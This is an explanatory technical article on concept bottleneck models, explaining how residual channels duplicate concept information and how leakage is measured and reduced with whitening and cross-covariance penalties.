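# Decorrelating concepts and residuals in concept bottleneck models, and what it costs in accuracy

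## Concept bottlenecks, incomplete concepts and the residual

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space", from an input such as a knee X-ray. It then predicts a label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to the label and how changing a concept affects it. The design works well only if the named concepts contain everything in the input that the label depends on. They often do not, so designers add a residual, which is a second, unlabelled channel from the input to the label. The residual restores accuracy, but it tends to carry the concepts as well, which weakens the link between concepts and label that the design was meant to provide. Several research groups have proposed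 training penalties to remove linear correlation between the concepts and the residual or, more strictly, all statistical dependence. Researchers disagree about how much these penalties reduce accuracy and whether the separation is worth having.

### The bottleneck and its training

In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals already used human-named attributes as an intermediate step, but networks trained directly from input to label later overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept. The literature has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

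In symbols, the model computes

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where the concept predictor g turns the input x into k concept values, and the label predictor f turns those values into a predicted label ŷ. Each training example consists of an input x, its annotated concepts c and its true label y. The concept loss measures how far g(x) lies from c, summed over the concepts. The label loss measures how far ŷ lies from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising the two losses:

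- **Independent training.** The concept predictor learns from inputs and annotated concepts, and the label predictor learns separately from annotated concepts and labels. The label predictor meets a predicted concept for the first time at test time.
- **Sequential training.** The concept predictor learns first. The label predictor then learns from its outputs, and so can adapt to its usual mistakes.
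- **Joint training.** Both parts learn together, by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

On a task of telling 200 bird species apart by 112 attributes, the joint model of Koh and colleagues misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with about 24% for the other two kinds and 17.5% for a standard network. But joint training, though more accurate than the other two, also lets the label loss change the concept values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, gives the example of an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail", neither of which separates cats from dogs. A jointly trained concept predictor can still give "fur" a slightly higher probability than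 "tail" for every cat and do the reverse for every dog. The label predictor can learn to use this difference to tell the two apart, and a user who looks at the probabilities can't know that it does.

### Why users want to intervene

Besides providing an explanation, the bottleneck lets a user intervene by overwriting a predicted concept with the correct value, after which the label predictor computes the label again. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can switch that concept off. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their annotated values. On knee X-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Intervention makes most sense where concepts are easier to judge than labels, as with birds, since far more people can see the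 colour of a wing than can name the species.

Interventions have uses besides correction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that an expert can also supply a concept as a hint before the model processes the image. It adds that interventions also test the model, because if the label does not respond to a concept as an expert would expect, the model is not using the concept as the expert does. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) ties interventions to human oversight of AI in high-risk settings and stresses that most real interventions are partial, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

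An intervention changes only a value inside the model, so it can improve a prediction even when the concept does not cause the label, as long as the two are correlated. Interventions do not always help, though. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss very little weight in a joint model of the X-ray task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the units no longer matched their named concepts well.

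### Complete and incomplete concept sets

The literature uses mutual information to define exactly when the concepts suffice. The mutual information I(A;B) of two quantities A and B is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is usually measured in bits.

If A is a fair coin toss, I(A;B) is 1 bit when B truthfully reports that toss and 0 when B reports the toss of an unrelated coin.

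The mutual information between two variables is zero exactly when they are statistically independent. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C), measures how much information the input X still provides about the label Y once the concepts C are known. Espinosa Zarlenga defines a concept set as complete when this amount is close to zero. Havasi and colleagues call the exact case, I(Y;X|C) = 0, the Markovian assumption of CBMs.

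Verghese and colleagues define incompleteness slightly differently, as H(Y|C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the label remains when the concepts are known. The two definitions can give different results when labels are noisy. If two radiologists often give the same X-ray different grades, some uncertainty about the grade remains however many concepts are known, and nothing in the image would remove it. A residual can use only information from the image, so I(Y;X|C) is the better guide to what it could contribute.

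CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "aquatic mammals", for example, consists of beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses the superclasses as concepts and the classes as labels. A model given only the correct superclass has to guess among five classes, so it will be right at most 20% of the time, compared with 1% for a guess among all 100.

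In the same example, if all classes are equally common and the photograph determines the class, identifying the class takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The superclass supplies log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The remaining log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, are I(Y;X|C), the information about which of the superclass's five members the picture shows. A residual would have to add this information. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score, I(Y;C) divided by I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts hold. Here it is 0.65. Concepts can therefore hold about two thirds of the information and still limit accuracy to one fifth, so a respectable completeness score does not guarantee good accuracy.

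Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody thought to annotate scales. Methods that obtain concepts automatically from large pretrained models avoid the annotation, but they still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks in their own published evaluations.

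Two other weaknesses produce similar symptoms. The first is noisy annotations, as in the bird dataset. Koh and colleagues cleaned these by majority vote, so if more than half of the pictured crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. The second is a poor concept predictor, which can occur even with a good concept set. The CIFAR-100 bottleneck that Zabounidis and colleagues trained reached 20% accuracy, the most that superclasses alone allow, when they supplied the true superclasses, but only 11% on its own predictions. Better concept prediction could recover those nine points, but not the other 80, because the superclasses don't contain the information needed to tell their member classes apart.

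### Adding a residual

The usual remedy gives the label predictor a second input:

ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)).

The function r maps the input to a vector of m numbers, the residual, which has no annotations. With m = 0, the model is a plain CBM. Papers also call the residual a side channel, a bypass or a set of unsupervised concepts. The designs differ mainly in how the residual is fitted and whether a user can remove it.

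The simplest way to add a residual is to widen the bottleneck with units that have no annotated concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, added one such unit alongside the annotated ones, hoping it would learn a concept missing from the annotations. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call this arrangement a hybrid CBM. They found that the extra units improve accuracy but make interventions markedly less effective.

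Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, wanted the unlabelled units to be interpretable as well. They borrowed from self-explaining networks, which predict with a weighted sum of learned concepts and compute new weights for each input. Their training loss adds two terms to the label and concept losses. One keeps the weights stable under small changes, and the other rewards unlabelled units for retaining information about the image. On the bird dataset, this model, with 256 total units, beat a CBM with the 112 annotated attributes. None of the four loss terms penalises overlap between labelled and unlabelled units.

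A hybrid post-hoc CBM starts from a trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou first build a concept-based predictor on the network's internal representation and freeze it. They then fit a second, linear predictor, the residual, to the whole representation and add its output to the first predictor's to make up for what the concepts missed. Because the concept predictor never changes, a user can remove the residual and see how well the concepts perform alone. On CIFAR-100, with 170 visual concepts in place of the superclasses, the residual raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the original network's 70%. Correcting a concept always shifts the scores in this additive design, but a strong residual can outweigh the shift, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

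Havasi and colleagues make the residual a short list of binary latent concepts. They add a small auxiliary network that uses only the known concepts to estimate how likely each setting of the latent concepts is. The model can then average over the latent concepts and predict from the known concepts alone. For the CIFAR-100 superclasses, averaging would spread the prediction over the five members of each superclass again, and accuracy would fall back to about 20%. The gap between predictions with and without the residual also gives an estimate of the completeness score.

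None of the three training modes suits a model with a residual. Independent and sequential training need a target for everything in the bottleneck before the label predictor starts to learn, but the residual has no target and can learn only from the label loss. Joint training can train the residual, but it also lets the label loss reshape the concept values, as with the fur and the tail. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore use what they call semi-independent training. The label predictor receives the annotated concepts and the current residual. The gradient of the label loss, the signal used to update the network, flows back through the residual but not through the concepts, which learn only from the concept loss. This prevents a hidden code in the concept values, so any remaining duplication is between the concepts and the residual. At test time, predicted concepts replace the annotated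 ones, so the label predictor has to work with concept errors it didn't see in training, as it does after independent training.

### The concepts can travel twice

Semi-independent training does not control what the residual contains. For example, the residual could hold only a class's position, from one to five, in an alphabetical list of its superclass. Otter is third among the aquatic mammals. If the concept predictor misclassifies a photograph of an otter as "small mammals", whose third member is the rabbit, the model predicts "rabbit". When a user corrects the superclass, the prediction changes to "otter".

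Now suppose the residual holds a complete guess at the class, "rabbit", including its superclass. The label predictor can copy that guess and ignore the concept, so the answer stays "rabbit" when the user makes the same correction.

On photographs where both channels are right, the two models are equally accurate, and neither the label loss nor the concept loss favours the first over the second. But the position from one to five shares no information with the superclass, while the complete class shares all 4.32 bits of it. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel might implicitly reason about a concept that the user is trying to change. They suggested regularising the channel or training it against an adversary trained to detect the existing concepts.

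Mahinpei and colleagues then saw this in a toy problem with three mutually independent concepts, where the label was positive if at least two of them held. They annotated two concepts and left a free unit for the third. Across repeated runs, the free unit did not consistently learn the missing concept, and in some runs it encoded information about the two annotated ones. There, the residual could still have learned the missing concept. When the concept set is complete, anything the residual learns about the label is already in the concepts.

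## What concept-residual leakage is and how it is measured

Zabounidis and colleagues call this duplication concept-residual leakage. They want the concepts C and the residual R to be statistically independent, so they count any mutual information between the two, I(C;R) > 0, as leakage.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) renamed concept-residual leakage "concept-residual overlap" in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*. The new name avoids confusion, because many papers on concept models use "leakage" for something that can happen inside the concept scores even without a residual.

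### Leakage inside the concept scores

A concept score is usually a probability, and its decimals can carry more than the presence or absence of one concept, as with "fur" and "tail" in the animal classifier. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two forms of it. Concepts-task leakage is surplus information about the label, and interconcept leakage is surplus information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga defines both by comparing a predicted concept, Ĉᵢ, with its annotation, Cᵢ:

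Concepts-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), with j different from i

The right-hand sides are baselines, and only information above them counts as leakage. Bone spurs and narrow joint spaces both accompany arthritis, so even a perfect score for bone spurs would give some information about the joint space. Interconcept leakage makes sense only for two different concepts. If j were equal to i, the right-hand side would be I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ), which is the entropy of Cᵢ, or the total uncertainty about it. No score can provide more information about Cᵢ than that, so the inequality could never hold.

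One remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues hold that such "hard" concepts avoid leakage, whereas *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues that they also leak, but less. The training procedure may explain part of the disagreement. In the hard models of Havasi and colleagues, the label predictor is trained on annotated concepts, so it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the predicted ones. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts could exploit errors that vary with the label, for instance if the concept predictor missed tails more often on cats than on dogs.

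Parisini and colleagues found that their two scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. But both scores concern only the concept channel, so neither would rise if a model passed on perfectly accurate zeros and ones for its concepts while its residual copied all of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga extends the vocabulary to residuals by treating the residual as a representation that all the concepts share and that may carry both forms of leakage. This makes "leakage" a much wider term. Information that the label requires and the concepts lack then counts as task leakage, even though designers add the residual to supply it.

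### New information in the residual

A standard identity, the chain rule for mutual information, separates the copying from the useful addition:

I(R;C,Y) = I(R;C) + I(R;Y|C).

The left-hand side is everything the residual reveals about the concepts and the label together. On the right, I(R;C) is the leakage, and I(R;Y|C) is what the residual adds about the label for someone who already knows the concepts. For CIFAR-100, with superclasses as concepts, three possible residuals divide up as follows:

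| What the residual holds | Leakage (bits) | New information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Position within the superclass | 0 | 2.32 |
| Superclass only | 4.32 | 0 |
| Complete class | 4.32 | 2.32 |

Real concepts are rarely independent. Suppose the annotations include "fur" but not "scales", and the residual learns to detect only scales. Few animals have both, so the residual shares information with "fur", and I(C;R) is above zero even though the residual has copied nothing. Measures of interconcept leakage can subtract a baseline computed from the annotations, but no such baseline exists here because the missing concept isn't annotated. I(C;R) alone therefore can't distinguish redundant copying from a real correlation between known and missing concepts.

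It is easier to check whether the residual adds anything. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares two residual models with a linear classifier given the true concepts, on animal photographs with an incomplete set of attributes. Both residual models were more accurate, which suggests that they used information beyond the concepts. The comparison is not conclusive, because a non-linear classifier might have extracted more from the same attributes. With complete concept sets, the gains over existing CBMs were comparatively small, as expected.

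The completeness score puts a number on how much there is to add. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, so Havasi and colleagues estimate it from the model's own predictions:

completeness ≈ (H(Y) + a) / (H(Y) + b).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the model receives any input. The term b is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the true label when it computes the latent concepts from the image. The term a is the same average when the auxiliary network predicts the latent concepts from the known ones. Both are zero or negative, since probabilities never exceed one.

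In the CIFAR-100 example, H(Y) is 6.64 bits. An ideal model with access to the image gives the true class a probability of 1, so b is 0. Without the image, it gives each of the five classes in the superclass a probability of 1/5, so a is log₂(1/5), or −2.32. The estimate is (6.64 − 2.32) / 6.64, or 0.65, which agrees with the exact score.

The result is the same whether the residual holds the position or the complete class, because an auxiliary network guessing the complete class from the superclass still has five candidates and spreads its guess evenly. The completeness score therefore measures how much information the concepts lack, not how much concept information the residual repeats. It also depends on a well-trained model. If the model makes poor use of the image, the denominator shrinks and the concepts look more complete than they are.

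### Leakage is not the same as reliance

Leakage is a relation between the concepts and the residual, while reliance depends on how the label predictor uses them. For example, a model whose residual holds the class's position within its superclass relies heavily on the residual, since accuracy would drop from 100% to 20% without it, but there is no leakage.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the residual holds the complete class, but the label predictor takes only the position from it and the superclass from the concept. A user's correction of the superclass then works just as it would in a model without leakage, despite the 4.32 bits of duplicated information. Some researchers therefore measure directly how much the predictor relies on the residual, for example with the Sidechannel Independence Score.

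### Three tests by intervention

Zabounidis and colleagues doubt that a measure of dependence is enough by itself, partly because nobody knows how low it must be on a given dataset to prevent harmful leakage. They propose replacing the contents of one channel at test time and recording the accuracy of the label:

- A positive concept intervention computes f(c, r(x)), with the annotated concepts c in place of the predicted ones.
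- A random concept intervention computes f(g(x′), r(x)), where x′ is another input drawn at random.
- A random residual intervention computes f(g(x), r′), where r′ is an arbitrary residual.

The right outcome depends on the concept set. Besides complete sets, Zabounidis and colleagues distinguish incomplete sets that are still useful for the task, such as the CIFAR-100 superclasses, from sets so poor that a bottleneck trained on them does no better than chance. A model without leakage should behave as follows:

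| Concept set | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accuracy matches a plain CBM given correct concepts, because these contain all that the label depends on. | Accuracy falls close to chance, because the residual offers no second route to the label. | Accuracy hardly changes, because the residual had nothing to add. |
| Incomplete but useful | Accuracy exceeds that of a plain CBM given correct concepts, because the residual supplies part of what they lack. | Accuracy falls by about what the concepts contributed, or close to chance if the residual is only meaningful alongside them. | Accuracy falls towards what the concepts achieve alone, because the information they lack is now wrong. |
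| Useless | Accuracy hardly changes, because even correct values reveal nothing about the label. | Accuracy hardly changes, because the label predictor has no reason to use the concepts. | Accuracy falls close to chance, because only the residual was informative. |

Zabounidis and colleagues state most of these expectations. For correct but useless concepts, they predict only that decorrelation will probably reduce accuracy, because it restricts what the residual can represent. The table's entry for that case instead follows from the definition of a useless set.

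Two idealised CIFAR-100 models show how the tests work. In the position model, the residual holds the class's position within its superclass. In the copying model, it holds the complete class, which the label predictor copies. The superclasses and residuals are always correct, so both models score 100%, and supplying correct superclasses changes nothing. With random superclasses, the position model falls to 5%, because another photograph has the same superclass one time in twenty, but the copying model stays at 100%. With random residuals, the position model falls to 20%, the highest accuracy possible from superclasses alone, and the copying model falls to 1%.

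Replacing predicted concepts with correct ones reveals leakage only on images where the concept predictor was wrong and the predicted label still follows the residual instead of the corrected concepts. On all other images, the concepts and the residual support the same label, so the label predictor can use either. This is consistent with Zabounidis and colleagues' finding that models with no protection against leakage still improved when given correct concepts. Two of their decorrelated bird models both reached 96% accuracy with correct concepts, but with random concepts one kept 60% accuracy and the other fell to 19%.

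A plain bottleneck with no residual, under the same intervention, is a better reference for "close to chance" than one divided by the number of classes. With random concepts, it scored 2% on the 200 bird species and 39% on the knee X-rays, which have four grades. The knee score exceeds 25% because another patient's concepts often belong to a knee of the same grade, and some grades are more common than others.

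The bottom row of the table is harder to illustrate. The bird attributes without majority voting are noisy but far from useless, although Zabounidis and colleagues treat them as a useless set. Their plain bottleneck reached 47% accuracy with these attributes, where chance is 0.5%. In the test with correct concepts, replacing the predicted attributes with the annotated ones lowered that bottleneck's accuracy to 37%. The annotations for a single photograph were evidently worse inputs than the model's own predictions, so low accuracy in this test need not come from a residual.

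### Measuring dependence directly

Leakage can also be measured as the dependence between concepts and residual, without involving the label predictor. Cross-correlation requires the least computation of any such measure, but it detects only linear relations. Suppose a residual takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a concept is present whenever the residual is not 0. Their correlation is zero because the concept is as common at −1 as at 1, even though the residual completely determines the concept.

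Mutual information detects such cases, since it compares whole distributions:

I(C;R) = D_KL(P(C,R) ‖ P(C)P(R)).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. P(C,R) is the distribution of concepts and residuals that occur together in real images. P(C)P(R) is the distribution of pairs formed by combining the concepts of one image with the residual of another, which is essentially what a random concept intervention does. In a model without leakage, these shuffled pairs resemble real ones, and the label predictor was trained on similar pairs. In a leaky model, many of them are contradictory, such as the superclass "aquatic mammals" with a residual for "rabbit". The label predictor was not trained to resolve such conflicts, and the intervention shows whether the concepts or the residual determine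 its prediction.

Researchers can only estimate mutual information for continuous vectors. Zabounidis and colleagues did so by training an auxiliary network on each finished model. To test which measure better predicts accuracy with correct concepts, they fitted a straight line for each dataset and residual size. On CIFAR-100 with a residual of eight numbers, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounted for (r²) was 0.129 for cross-correlation and 0.882 for estimated mutual information.

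Mutual information predicted performance better than cross-correlation at five of the six residual sizes with results for CIFAR-100, and at six of seven for the knee X-rays. The exception in both cases was a residual of one number, where cross-correlation did slightly better. On the bird dataset with majority voting, cross-correlation was the better predictor at five of seven sizes, including a residual of four numbers, where its r² was 0.701 against 0.081 for mutual information. Zabounidis and colleagues' conclusion that mutual information predicts performance strongly except in small residuals therefore does not fit the bird results well. One possible reason is that the bird models' accuracies varied little. In the main results, they ranged from 93% to 96% with correct concepts, compared with 68% to 83% on CIFAR-100.

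Even the high r² values rest on little evidence. The study compared four kinds of residual model over three random seeds, so each line would be fitted to at most twelve points. One of the four was trained to minimise the same estimate of mutual information that served as the predictor, and on CIFAR-100 it was also the most accurate with correct concepts. If one method differs greatly from the other three, r² can be high even when the measure is a poor predictor of the differences among those three. The regressions also predict accuracy with correct concepts, the test that misses the most leakage, so they do not show how well either measure predicts behaviour with random concepts.

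In their 2026 work, Zabounidis and colleagues define one group of metrics for the extent of the overlap and another for its effects on interpretability, concept importance and the effectiveness of interventions. They report significant overlap in standard residual models across five datasets, including CIFAR-100, the bird images and the knee X-rays.

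## Removing linear correlation: whitening and cross-covariance penalties

The simplest way to reduce leakage between concepts and residual is to remove their linear correlation during training. Whitening does this by transforming the activations so that no two units correlate. A cross-covariance penalty instead adds a loss term that grows with the covariance between concepts and residual. Both methods target only linear correlation, so neither guarantees that the concepts and residual are independent.

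### Whitening step by step

Whitening operates on a batch, the group of b training examples that the network processes together. Each example produces k concept activations and m residual activations.

1. Write the activations as a matrix X with one row per example and k + m columns, concepts first.
2. Subtract each column's mean, which gives the centred matrix X_c.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ = X_cᵀX_c / b. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its other entries hold the covariances between units.
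4. Factor the matrix as Σ = DΛDᵀ. The columns of D, the eigenvectors, are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions.
5. Multiply each centred row by Σ^(−1/2) = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ.

The last step rotates the data onto the eigenvectors, rescales every direction to a variance of 1, and rotates the data back. The rotation back distinguishes ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening from other kinds and keeps the new values as close as possible to the old ones.

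For example, take one concept unit c and one residual unit r, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a covariance of 0.8. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for the direction in which c and r rise together, and 0.2, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Whitening gives

c′ = 1.49c − 0.75r
r′ = 1.49r − 0.75c.

Both outputs have variance 1, and their covariance is 0. But c′ now contains some of the residual, so a designer who wants c′ to represent the concept has to apply the concept loss after whitening.

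Whitening also removes correlations among the concepts. Bone spurs and narrow joint spaces tend to occur together, so if a fully whitened layer gives them uncorrelated scores, at least one score must deviate from the annotations for its concept.

### Iterative normalization

Computing eigenvectors for every batch is slow on graphics processors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoid it by approximating Σ^(−1/2) with repeated matrix multiplications. They first divide Σ by its trace, the sum of all the variances, to get a matrix Σ_N whose eigenvalues sum to 1. This ensures that the following updates converge:

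P₀ = I
P_k = ½(3P_(k−1) − P_(k−1)³ Σ_N), for k = 1, …, T.

Here I is the identity matrix. After T updates, P_T divided by the square root of the trace is the estimate of Σ^(−1/2).

Each update stretches the data along every eigenvector by a factor of at most 1.5. Directions with a large share of the total variance reach their target variance after one or two updates, but those with a small share need many. If the updates stop early, the variances along the eigenvectors are still unequal and some correlation remains.

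The table gives the correlation remaining between c and r after T updates. The first row continues the example above. In the second row, the same pair belongs to a layer of 32 units, and the other 30 have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with every other unit.

| Layer | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
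| 32 units | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

In the larger layer, every direction has a small share of the variance, so the first few updates stretch all of them almost equally and barely change the correlation. Real layers often have a few dominant directions, and correlations along them would disappear sooner.

More updates are not always better. Huang and colleagues tried T = 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. Training was least efficient at 0 and 7, and test accuracy was significantly worse at 7, so they used 5 in most later experiments. They attribute the harm from too many updates to the noise that whitening adds. An image's whitened values depend on the other images in its batch, and whitening most stretches the directions with the least variance, which may contain mostly noise. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional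 Unit Optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which fewer iterations whiten less thoroughly but make training more stable.

At test time, the network uses running averages of the mean and whitening matrix from training, so the outputs are only approximately white, even with a high T.

### From concept whitening to a game of tag

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, adapted an algorithm that Huang and colleagues had developed for faster training and better accuracy, and used it to make a layer interpretable. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so Chen and colleagues could learn a rotation that aligns each chosen concept with its own axis. Ordinary training updates reduce the label loss while the rotation stays fixed, and every 20 batches a separate update turns the axes towards example images of their concepts.

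On a large collection of scene photographs, replacing one normalisation layer with this module changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. For example, a ResNet18 went from 54.5% to 53.9%, and a DenseNet161 from 55.3% to 55.5%. The module also separated the concepts. The ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept averaged 0.35, compared with 0.94 in a standard network.

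Concept whitening passes all the axes to later layers, including those without an assigned concept, so it does not create a bottleneck. The unassigned axes resemble a residual that is uncorrelated with the concept axes but otherwise unrestricted. Zabounidis and colleagues consider it unclear how much disentanglement the method achieved.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) introduced an explicit residual in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a team of simulated robots by trial and error to defend a goal in a game of tag against attackers that moved randomly or swept in from the left or right. They defined five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was within tagging range, which strategy the attackers were following, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent.

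The experiment compared three designs: one with all five kinds of concept and no residual, one with only range, strategy and target concepts plus a residual, and a baseline with no concepts. The networks whitened concepts and residual together, using two iterations (T = 2) because more tended to destabilise training. The concept loss applied to the whitened values.

The table shows how often the defenders won. Where there are two figures, the second is the win rate when a program corrected every wrong concept during play.

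| Game | No concepts | Three kinds of concept and a residual | Five kinds of concept, no residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51%, 55% | 83%, 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55%, 57% | 74%, 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32%, 40% | 78%, 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10%, 0% | 25%, 95% |

The residual partly made up for the missing concepts. With the same three kinds of concept but no residual, the defenders won 23% of the simulated two-a-side games and 27% of the three-a-side games. But the results with a residual were unstable. The two-a-side average of 51% came from two training runs and had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

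Corrections produced a statistically significant improvement only for the model without a residual on real robots, and that result comes from 20 games. The model with a residual had no orientation or position concepts to correct, and these mattered most for winning. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that its residual also encoded observations that differed between the simulation and the real world, which corrections could not change.

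The study does not show what whitening contributed, because all three designs included the whitening layer. Zabounidis and colleagues cite the study in their later image benchmark as evidence that disentanglement improved interventions, but it cannot establish this without an unwhitened comparison. It is also uncertain how much correlation whitening removed. The two-a-side model with a residual had a 32-unit bottleneck, and in the 32-unit example above, two updates reduced a correlation of 0.80 only to 0.78.

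### The cross-covariance penalty

The alternative to whitening leaves the activations as they are and adds a term to the training loss. Let C be the b × k matrix of concept activations in a batch and R the b × m matrix of residual activations, both centred. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of their covariance matrix:

M = CᵀR / b
L = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ².

Each entry Mᵢⱼ is the covariance between concept i and residual unit j, so the penalty is zero only when every concept is uncorrelated with every residual unit in the batch.

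*Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (Cheung, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) uses half this sum as a penalty in an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then reconstructs it. Some of the units predict labels, such as a facial expression, and the others can encode anything else that helps with reconstruction. Without the penalty, changing the expression label had no effect on the reconstructed face, because the other units encoded the expression too. *scCBGM* (2026) applies the full sum to known and unknown factors in single-cell data.

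Whitening changes the entire covariance matrix of the bottleneck, but the cross-covariance penalty affects only the covariances between concepts and residual units. Concepts such as bone spurs and narrow joint spaces can therefore remain as correlated with each other as they are in patients.

The network can also lower the penalty without reducing any correlation, because covariance depends on scale. If it divides every residual activation by 10, the penalty falls by a factor of 100, and the label predictor can multiply its weights for the residual by 10 to make the same predictions. Full whitening prevents this by fixing the variance of every unit.

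Zabounidis and colleagues use the penalty in their benchmark, but their printed formula differs from the one above in two respects. One is that it sums only the entries with i ≠ j. Leaving out the diagonal makes sense for the covariance matrix of a single layer, where the diagonal holds each unit's variance, and *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) omits it for that reason. In a concept-by-residual matrix, however, the diagonal pairs each concept with the residual unit of the same number, and the numbering of the residual units is arbitrary. If the concepts are independent of one another, residual unit 1 could copy concept 1 without adding anything to the penalty.

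The printed formula also does not centre the activations. Suppose a concept is 1 in half of the images and 0 in the others, and a residual unit is 1 exactly when the concept is 0. Their product is 0 for every image, so the uncentred entry is 0, even though the correlation is −1 and the residual determines the concept. The paper doesn't link to code, so the experiments may have used a different formula. If they used the printed one, the benchmark results for this penalty may underestimate how well a centred sum over all entries could work.

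### Losses that separate the concepts from each other

Some losses with similar names have a different purpose. Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, propose a concept orthogonal loss, which compares the internal features of different images in a batch. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If d₁ is the similarity between images with the same value of a concept and d₂ the similarity between images with different values, the loss is

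(1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The loss draws images that share a concept value together and makes the features of the others perpendicular.

Sheth and Kahou wanted to make concept predictions more accurate. Adding the loss to their model raised its accuracy in classifying bird species from 83.6% to 84.1%. Their label predictor receives only the concepts, so there is no residual to separate from them. A residual added to this model could copy every concept without changing the loss.

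### What remains when the covariance is zero

*LEACE* (2023), which studies how to remove a concept from a network's representation, proves that a representation "linearly guards" a concept exactly when every covariance between the two is zero. No linear predictor can then use the representation to predict the concept better than a constant guess would. But non-linear predictors may still recover the concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

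Consider two concepts, "black wings" (c₁) and "hooked beak" (c₂), that are independent and each present in half of the images. The residual r is 1 when exactly one of them is present, an operation known as exclusive or (XOR). The four rows are equally likely:

| c₁ | c₂ | r = c₁ XOR c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both c₁ and r are 1 in one row out of four, so

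Cov(c₁, r) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0,

and the same holds for c₂. Whitening would only centre and rescale the three variables, and the cross-covariance penalty would be zero. Yet the two concepts together determine r completely. Without them, r has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and with them it has none, so

I(c₁,c₂; r) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Even a non-linear test would miss this leakage if applied to one concept at a time, because r is independent of each concept separately. But a label predictor with several layers can combine r with c₁ to reconstruct c₂. If the true label depends only on whether the beak is hooked, correcting "hooked beak" may then leave the predicted label unchanged, while correcting "black wings" changes it.

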